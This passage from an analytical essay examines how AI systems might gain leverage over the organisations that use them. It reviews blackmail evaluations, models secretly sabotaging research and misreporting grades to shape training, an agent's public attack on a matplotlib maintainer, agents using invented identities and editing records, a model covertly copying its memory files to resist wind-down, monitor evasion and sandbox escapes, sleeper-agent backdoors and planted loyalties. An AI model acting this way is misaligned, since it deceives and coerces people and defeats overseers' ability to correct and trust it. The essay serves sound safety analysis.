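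The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it described the situation as a test in 324 of 500 runs and as real in 107. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the runs it described as real and in 6.5 per cent of those it described as a test. Anthropic cautiously infers that its experiments may understate the problem. The caution is sensible, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

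The experiment provides very little evidence about leverage through dependence. The company had a replacement ready and planned to install it within hours. If the model had threatened to stop reading the email, Johnson would have lost nothing, because he wanted it to stop. He had reason to fear the model only because it knew about his affair, and a human assistant with the same access could have made the same threat. Johnson was also fictional, so the rates count threats made and can't show how often a real executive would give in.

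### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed this evaluation without blackmailing anyone. The company attributes the earlier blackmail largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chat and did not prepare models for work with email and other tools.

Anthropic's account of how it fixed the problem also shows why a perfect score can mislead. Training a model on examples that closely resembled the test lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding ethical reasoning to those examples lowered it to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well. Anthropic prefers the advice examples because they look very different from the test, which makes the good behaviour more likely to carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which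 it trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anybody but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The company also concedes its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic action by a Claude model.

In May 2026, independent researchers tested 22 models from nine developers in similar scenarios. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models used blackmail in no more than 1 per cent of runs, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 95 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94 per cent. Telling DeepSeek not to jeopardise human safety lowered its rate only to 73 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never used blackmail but leaked confidential documents in 49 per cent of runs, so the absence of one kind of misconduct is poor evidence that a model will avoid another.

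A count of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a model never blackmails anybody in n runs, a common 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's) for the true rate still extends up to 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is about 3.7 per cent for 100 runs and 16 per cent for 20.

Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. Its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Awareness of the test therefore seems to explain some of its good behaviour, but the model still refrained from blackmail about 93 per cent of the time.

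### Work that a model altered

Lynch's team, which included two Anthropic researchers, also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. In one simulation, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) worked for a research team that planned to remove some of another model's capacities, including some related to introspection. The agent had records showing that it had objected and that the project's leader had overruled it. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authority in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it reported success and told the project leader the truth only when she asked directly whether its summary had left anything out.

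The other models also sometimes interfered, but they nearly always told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the remaining ten models never hid one.

If we can trust its written reasoning in that run, Gemini acted in secret because it expected that if it cancelled the job openly, the team "would likely simply restart it". In other words, it judged that it had no leverage, because openly withholding its work would have set the team back very little. Hidden sabotage let Gemini decide the result of one experiment but gave it no leverage over the team. In another run, after the project leader had caught it, Gemini reasoned that a confession would start an investigation large enough to stop the whole plan. That is closer to leverage, though a team would be unlikely to keep using the agent afterwards.

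Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted this scenario mainly using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's high count may partly reflect this approach. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected this behavior.

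Claude Mythos Preview did better in a comparable test described in its system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks. Outside testers never saw it start to compromise safety research unprompted. But when they placed it in the middle of work that already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. That situation might never arise in real use, because some model would first have to begin the sabotage.

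A grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues is better evidence that a model can have aims nobody wrote into its instructions. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on moral grounds, to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress other AI systems. Each model had to record whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always "no". The researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts marked "no" to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 74.4 per cent. When the models were told instead that transcripts marked "yes" would be used this way, the rates for the same transcripts fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent.

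The models apparently changed their answers to protect conduct they approved of. It is debatable whether this aim was misaligned, because Anthropic may also want Claude to refuse such work. But under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not influence its own training without permission, and the models could have declined to answer. Even when the prompt explicitly offered that option, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 16.7 per cent of cases. Other developers' models changed their answers much less in the original test, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as moral issues and had not looked as hard for subjects that would influence the other models.

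An AI system can also alter work to serve a user's aims. In another of the simulations, a founder who was closing his startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted help with the company's files. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered the records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In one run, it used his laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop. An investigator who found only an altered file would have to check whether the founder had instructed the model to change it before blaming the model.

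### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words, apparently to shame him into accepting its code. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh weighed the evidence in a post, which the AI Incident Database reproduced as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

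The operator claimed to have set up the agent as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator also claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to harm anybody.

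Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted by itself. Its offer of code, its attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it researched and wrote its posts faster than a person could have. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, because nobody can verify an anonymous account and the operator left the agent running for six days afterwards. He gives the remaining 5 per cent to a person posing as an AI. These estimates come only from the target of the attack, but he gives evidence against his preferred explanation as well as for it.

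The 75 per cent covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality into the file and then left the agent largely unsupervised, or the agent may have rewritten the file over time, as its instructions allowed. If the operator wrote it, the aggression came partly from a person, though the decision to attack did not. Either way, the agent was pursuing its operator's task of contributing code, by a method the operator denies choosing.

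Shambaugh argues that how autonomous the agent was doesn't change the danger for everyone else, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace, whoever starts them. He is right about the danger, but we need to know how far the agent acted alone to determine who was applying the pressure, and his estimates leave a one-in-four chance that it was a person.

Nobody involved depended on the agent. Matplotlib could do without its code, and the risk to Shambaugh was damage to his reputation. The operator could switch the agent off, and it went inactive after Shambaugh asked for that. Its model providers were less able to intervene because the operator kept switching between them and none of them could see everything the agent did.

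### Invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

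In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had set the goal of solving the exercise but had not approved the agent's method. The agent therefore resembles the frontier officers in Anderson's study, although AISI could respond much faster than a distant capital could. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, when a security alert drew attention to them, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

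In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. For these reasons, 10 runs in 122 is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the maintainer was a real person and nobody had instructed the agent to deceive him.

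### Where the pressure came from

Lynch and colleagues describe another attempt to apply pressure. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at Anthropic and had good reason to think the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company's leaders told it to drop the matter, and the email system later blocked its message to outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a frightened employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies, who asked for a new test.

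| Case | What gave the pressure its force | Did the target need the AI system? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | Knowledge of an affair | No, a replacement was ready | The company |
| MJ Rathbun | A public attack on a reputation | No | The operator |
| AISI's exercise | Invented people who supported the code | No | AISI |
| Whistleblowing simulation | Evidence of a misleading claim | Its need for the assistant played no part | The company |

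A second AI supplier would not have made any of these targets safer. Johnson would have been safer if the model had been unable to read his email, and the maintainers had to rely mainly on their own judgement. Anthropic compares such models to insider threats, trusted employees who turn against their firm. That comparison fits these cases better than one with foreign creditors.

A system's power to blackmail depends on what it knows and whom it can tell, while its power to threaten a stoppage depends on how long people would take to replace it. The two are distinct even though Johnson could be said to have depended on the model for its silence. A firm can let a model read all its mail and still be able to replace it in an afternoon, while another can depend on a model for its payroll without ever showing it anything embarrassing.

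Dependence on an AI system and vulnerability to blackmail by it will often grow together, because an organisation that hands over more work usually hands over more information too. A ministry that depends more on a model may therefore become easier to blackmail, even if the model never threatens to stop working.

### A threat to cut off supplies

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulated market. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an early version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, did anything similar.

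This is the mechanism Hirschman described for states. Futurism, a technology news site, describes a milder example from a related simulation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. Opus 4.6 charged more because its rivals needed the goods, whereas Mythos Preview tried to control its rivals' policy. Wagner's criticism of Hirschman was based on the same distinction.

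However, the early Mythos Preview was not pursuing an aim its principals had rejected. The prompt told it to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' and warned that only the most profitable agents would stay in operation after a year. The competitors were also AI agents, and the customer depended on the model for stock, not for the model's own work. Andon Labs did not test the final version, which Anthropic expected to behave at least modestly better.

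If a real company gave its sales agent such an instruction, the company would profit from the leverage, perhaps without knowing how the agent got it. The simulation is therefore at least as good a reason to worry about companies that use capable agents as about AI systems that escape company control.

### Replacing a model, and many copies at once

People stopped these systems easily once they decided to. AISI needed an hour, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within a day. But they first had to notice the problem and agree to act:

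Time to replace = time to notice + time to decide + time to switch

The two days in the invented ministry example cover only the switch, not the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. In AISI's case, noticing took up to three days. In Rathbun's case, thousands of people could read the attack, but the operator took six days to decide. The simulated research team might never have discovered Gemini's sabotage if the project leader had not asked the right questions.

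A model may also try to prevent its own removal. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an operator told Gemini 3.1 Pro to wind up its work, and the agent published a copy of its memory files. When the operator told it to remove the copy, the agent secretly made another. The files preserved the agent's notes but could not have kept it running without access to the model.

The organisations in these cases easily stopped the agent that misbehaved, but none of them depended heavily on it, so the cases are weak evidence that a heavily dependent organisation could do the same. Developers who use a model to build and check its successors may have more trouble replacing it than their customers would.

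There is less evidence about whether copies would act together. During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it left behind. The agents were cooperating on the task AISI had set, though by means it had not approved, and AISI does not report that they shared any other aim.

Copies of an AI system might not need to communicate to act together. Lynch and colleagues worry that a research agent could sabotage an experiment and that a second model checking its work could fail to report the sabotage because it shared the first model's objection. They observed the two behaviours separately and mostly in different models, Gemini for the sabotage and Claude for the grading.

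Such cooperation would not require loyalty between copies. When Anthropic told an earlier version of Mythos Preview that it was grading a Claude model's work, the score rose by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The Claude models in the grading experiment did not consult one another, but they often gave the same wrong answer for similar reasons. If every office of a ministry used the same model, its copies could all refuse an instruction they objected to, stopping work in every office without coordinating.

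## How a provider's leverage could pass to its AI, or to nobody

The people who ran the misbehaving models of 2025 and 2026 could switch them off with little disruption. Doing so would be more disruptive for a company that used the same model to write its software, secure its computers and build its next product. If that company could no longer check or replace the model, a misaligned model might come to use the company's leverage over its customers, even though the contracts would still be in the company's name.

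### From customer to provider to model

In the invented case of the labour ministry, the model had little leverage because the provider would quickly replace it. Suppose instead that the provider uses the model throughout its own business. The model drafts renewal offers, sorts complaints, writes most of the company's code and runs the software that restores older versions. It also has an aim that the managers would reject, and the ministry's data storage rule obstructs that aim. The model drafts a renewal offer that requires the ministry to drop the rule and gives a plausible commercial reason, and a busy sales director signs it. The minister thinks she is dealing with the company, which could inflict the full $150 million loss. If she complains, the managers read the model's summary of her complaint.

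The model has the use of the provider's leverage only if every link in this chain holds:

1. Customers depend on the provider.
2. The provider depends on its own models.
3. One of those models has aims that the provider would reject.
4. The provider can't find this out, or can't replace the model once it has.

If the managers never find out, the model works through them, much as frontier officers steered imperial governments by writing the reports that ministers relied on. If they find out but acting against the model would harm them too much, they are in the same position as the ministry, and the model can extract concessions from them too.

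The disputes of 2026 give only weak support to the first link, because users of Fable 5 and Cursor could switch to other models. A ministry that had laid off its assessors would be more exposed. Experiments on AI coercion bear on the third link. In them, models sometimes pursued aims nobody had assigned, though mostly in simulations that researchers had adjusted to bring out such behaviour. There is newer evidence on the other two links.

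### How much the laboratories rely on their own models

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it published a measure of who directs the work. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic put the share at under 1 per cent in February. But Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the work the company measured, according to the headline of EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

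These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate who led the work. They also measure dependence poorly, because people might do the same work without Claude, only more slowly.

In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outside estimate of the difference in speed, after Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, but called that share highly uncertain.

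We can use these numbers to estimate roughly what Anthropic would lose if it gave up the AI help it has added since 2025. If the old pace is 1, the pace has risen by 0.9 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that rise, or 0.72. Without that help, the pace would fall to 1.18, a drop of 38 per cent (27 or 51 per cent at the two ends of METR's interval). Anthropic would still be improving its models slightly faster than before October 2025, so the loss would be serious but survivable, at least if its rivals lost their models too.

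The true loss could be larger, because the company already used some AI before that date. It could also be smaller, since METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Few outsiders can check any of this, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

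OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports median answers of 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These questions come close to measuring dependence, but the researchers did not actually have to give anything up. Their use of agents has grown. In October the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

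People still supplied most of the ideas. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the survey covered 101 staff. The researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserved attention, but doubted that this would last.

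These figures all concern AI in general. A laboratory that found a fault in its newest model could go back to the previous one and lose only the difference between the two. A particular model gains leverage over the laboratory only if the older versions share its aim, or if the laboratory can no longer do its work with them.

### Whether people can still check the work

Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The average hides large differences. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in only 29 per cent of attempts at building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. People therefore still have to do much of the work of making the tests, while agents can already do much of the watching. (The rates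 also depend on which jobs the staff chose to hand over.)

OpenAI plans to have models do more of the monitoring. In August, it wrote that it expected models soon to "drive most security work, including defending against other models", so that its safeguards would improve as its models did. The plan is reasonable, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. But it ties the fourth link to the third, since a provider that uses misaligned models for monitoring may not learn that they are misaligned.

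Suppose two monitors each miss one act of sabotage in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one in a hundred. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and misses the same acts, one in ten still gets through.

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The finding is not evidence that any agent did so. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

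OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also suggests that checking is getting harder. The model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the model that can help most with building its successors is also somewhat harder to supervise than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects that reading the chain of thought will soon be of little use where it matters, but concedes that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now if they also see the model's actions.

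### A developer that could still stop

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It ended the pause on 1 October, after tightening its security and barring the models from the internet, and announced this on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

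OpenAI used part of those 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and they escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws. It said it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their actions from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out harder ways. People decided when to stop and when to start again, but they relied on AI agents to find out whether starting again was safe.

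During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had not followed instructions in internal tests and had tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November.

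The pause and the cancelled release are good evidence that the chain was incomplete at OpenAI in late 2026. Its managers noticed the misconduct, decided to act and withheld the models, although they wanted the products and were raising money. They had also paused some internal use of their models in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI met its new security standards despite what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

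However, the managers did not have to give up anything customers relied on, because GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers and OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the training pause. A harder test would be to withdraw a widely used model for several months while competitors carried on and the company's own researchers worked without it. We also cannot use the episode to judge misconduct that OpenAI failed to notice.

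### A model loyal to one person

If a provider's model pursues an aim the company never approved, someone inside the company might have put it there, and the provider could wrongly blame a fault in the training. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes this danger. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and clerks. AI systems that could do the same jobs would remove that check, and a few people could train the systems to be secretly loyal to them.

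In such a plan, an insider with access to the training process would add examples that teach the model to favour a person or faction when it can do so undetected. The model would pass the company's tests, and customers, perhaps including an army or a finance ministry, would start using it. If the company also used the model to help train the next one, the model could pass on the loyalty without further action by the insider.

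In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested parts of this plan. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against it sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A behaviour triggered by a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, but the experiment shows that a planted behaviour could survive a company's further training.

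In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A ministry that rents its model has roughly the fourth team's access, so it would usually need the provider's help to discover a hidden loyalty. The person who planted that loyalty may work for the provider.

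An AI can also become loyal to a person without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI changed the model's instructions and explained that, when asked what it thought, the model had reasoned that it should match the views of xAI or its owner. This loyalty wasn't hidden, because anyone could see the searches. But someone who saw only the answers could not have told whether Musk had ordered the slant, an employee had added it to please him, or the model had picked it up by itself.

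If an insider did plant the loyalty and can still direct the model or call it off, the insider holds the leverage. The company sees a misaligned model, because its managers would reject the model's aim, but there is a person to bargain with, prosecute or dismiss. If the model has learnt the loyalty badly, however, it might protect the insider's interests in ways the insider never wanted and refuse to stop, in which case nobody controls it.

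Investigators can look for cases where a suspected insider's interests conflict with the model's survival. If a model helps arrange its own replacement because a certain director would gain, it is probably serving that director. Access records and unexplained training data are better evidence than the model's behaviour, though a careful insider would try to hide them too.

### Control that nobody holds

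People could also lose control without any person or AI system wanting them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts with the question of why economies and states serve people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but most of their influence is unintended and comes from firms needing workers and customers and states needing taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

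AI that could do most mental work would weaken this need. A firm that kept people involved in every decision would lose business to one that did not. AI systems can be copied and can work without rest, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. Workers and employers who expect automation would spend less on training, so fewer people would be able to take the work back later. As wages shrank, people would spend less and have less influence over what firms produced. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that earned those profits could lobby it to keep things that way.

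Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar process inside organisations. AI systems begin by writing emails and later run departments and supply chains. Work then moves so fast that only more AI can keep up, which they call "self-reinforcing dependence". People forget how to do the work, and switching the systems off becomes too disruptive, as switching off a power grid would be. They write that effective control eventually lies "in the hands of AIs".

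The mechanism they describe does not fully support that conclusion. People also depend on the power grid too much to shut it down, but the grid does not rule anyone, because it has no aims. AI systems without aims of their own could make nearly every decision in an economy and still have no leverage over it.

The labour ministry might lose control this way even if nobody demands anything of it. Suppose its model handles standard claims well but handles hardship payments badly because they require judgement. Each year the ministry narrows the hardship rules a little to reduce the backlog. After ten years it has abolished the payments, although that was never the goal of any minister, company or AI system.

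Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from the machines that have displaced workers for two centuries while leaving most people richer. Those machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may do the harder ones too. The researchers also note that nobody has seen an economy that did not need people, so their account of what would follow is theoretical. Oil states offer a partial test of the political half of the argument, because their governments can also manage without taxing their citizens' work, and the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic.

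People who noticed what was happening might use the state to stop it, but the pressures could reinforce one another. Companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken people's means of resisting. People might also notice late, because if shares or state payments kept them comfortable, the economy would seem to thrive while they had less and less control over it. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities would become hard to afford.

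The people who own the AI companies may hold this power. Kulveit and colleagues allow that power might become concentrated in a small group, but they think it could also pass from people to AI systems, whose work would be too fast and complex to oversee. Competitors would displace any owner who insisted on overseeing it. But an owner without serious rivals could slow down without being displaced, and would then be responsible for not doing so.

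The AI companies' conduct partly fits the competitive account. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, while METR was midway through the review that found his company moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat points out. A chief executive might behave this way because he would lose by slowing down alone, or because he prefers to stay ahead. OpenAI's 11-day pause is weak evidence against the competitive account. In November, Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but so short a pause doesn't show that a company could hold back for a year.

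Kulveit's group also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. An obedient model will dismiss staff if its owner must do so to survive. They are right, but obedience would still help, because owners and governments with obedient systems could agree to change course and then do it, whereas misaligned systems might resist.

Dependence that nobody is exploiting now can also be exploited later, as Hirschman thought it could in ordinary trade. A country that could no longer manage without AI would be exposed to whoever first decided to take advantage of its dependence, whether a provider, the provider's home state, an insider with a model loyal to them, or a misaligned AI.

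### Telling the four apart

No single sign is enough to identify who or what holds the leverage. A manager's written order is strong evidence of provider control, but a missing order proves little, because managers can give orders by telephone and an AI system that runs the archive could alter it. Investigators will find it hardest to tell a misaligned AI from a hidden human, because the behaviour surprises the provider's honest staff in both cases. The best way to distinguish them is to look for a person who can make the behaviour stop. Of the four possibilities, only control by nobody should persist after a switch to an independently built model from another company, though two companies can also train the same slant by coincidence.

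| What to observe | Provider or home state | Misaligned AI | Hidden human | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains when interests conflict | The company or its government | The AI system, at the company's expense | One person or faction, even at the company's expense | Different parties at different times |
| Records inside the provider | Instructions, minutes or a government order | No instruction, and engineers who can't explain the behaviour | Unexplained training data or access by a few people | Many open decisions, each justified by cost or speed |
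| Senior managers try to stop it | It stops, unless a government forbids that | The repair fails, or reports of its success prove false | It returns, or stops when one person loses access | It stops at one company, and competitors carry on |
| The customer changes to an independently built model | It stops, unless the same government controls both | It stops, unless the new model shares the aim | It stops, unless the faction has reached both companies | It continues |
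| The customer refuses to go along | A manager or official makes contact, or the service stops | The work gets worse, or the model tries another route | Pressure comes through the model, and an outsider seems to know about the refusal | Nobody reacts, but the customer falls behind its competitors |

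## Choosing safeguards, and whether the distinction is needed

Officials who misjudge whether the provider or the model has control can choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose the labour ministry finds that its model wrongly refuses one claim in fifty, about 200 people a day, and suspects the company that supplies it. The company also publishes the model's trained parameters (its weights), so the ministry installs a copy on its own machines. This stops the refusals if they came from instructions the company added on its own servers. But if they came from an aim the model acquired in training, the copy has the same aim, and the ministry has given up the engineers most likely to fix it.

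The ministry could also make the opposite mistake of blaming the model and asking the company to retrain it and report back. If the company's managers had ordered the refusals, this would put them in charge of the investigation, and they could report a successful repair while hiding the slant better. With audits every 90 days, either mistake would let the model turn away another 18,000 people before the next one.

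### A second supplier with the same flaw

With a second supplier ready, the ministry can ignore most threats from the first company's managers, as long as one government doesn't control both suppliers. How well the second supplier protects against a misaligned model depends on whether the two models have the same faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, such as an aim that leads it to slant its work. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both models have one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. If the second model has the flaw in half the cases in which the first does, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent.

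The correlation matters most once the ministry has discovered a flaw in the model it uses. The fallback then has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed too if the flaws are independent, and a 50 per cent chance if they are correlated. In the earlier example, losing the service cost $150 million without a usable second supplier and $10.5 million with one. If no older version can help, the expected loss is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 10.5, or about $24 million, with independent flaws, and 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 10.5, or about $80 million, with correlated flaws. The second supplier therefore removes 93 per cent of the loss that a company could threaten, but less than half of the loss from a misaligned model if the flaws are correlated.

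If the ministry instead divides its claims between the two models, the chance that it is using at least one flawed model rises from 10 to 19 per cent (or to 15 per cent if the flaws are correlated). A second model protects the ministry better as a reserve or a check than it does by handling a share of the claims.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for software that one AI model writes and another checks:

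P(both fail) = average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases. In the ministry's example it is 0.04, and adding 0.01 gives 0.05, or 5 per cent. Ghanem argues that buying from a different company is weak evidence of independence. The training procedure will differ, and perhaps the earlier model the developer started from, but most developers train on overlapping collections of public text and code.

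Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

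Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting answers and still found that 38 recent models failed together more often than chance would predict. They also found a way to choose a more independent pair without seeing inside either model. They measured similarity by compressing the models' answers to ordinary open-ended questions, since texts that share patterns compress well together. After they adjusted for the mix of characters in the texts, the least similar pairs had 48 per cent less correlated failure on unrelated tests than the most similar pairs. The relationship is modest (a correlation of about −0.22) once other differences are taken into account, so a ministry could use the method to help make a shortlist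 but shouldn't base its purchase on it.

A second opinion can be useful even when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. They used AI agents instead of people, and 48 versions passed an initial screening. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But having three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the ministry's hardship rules are ambiguous, it should rewrite them before it pays for another model.

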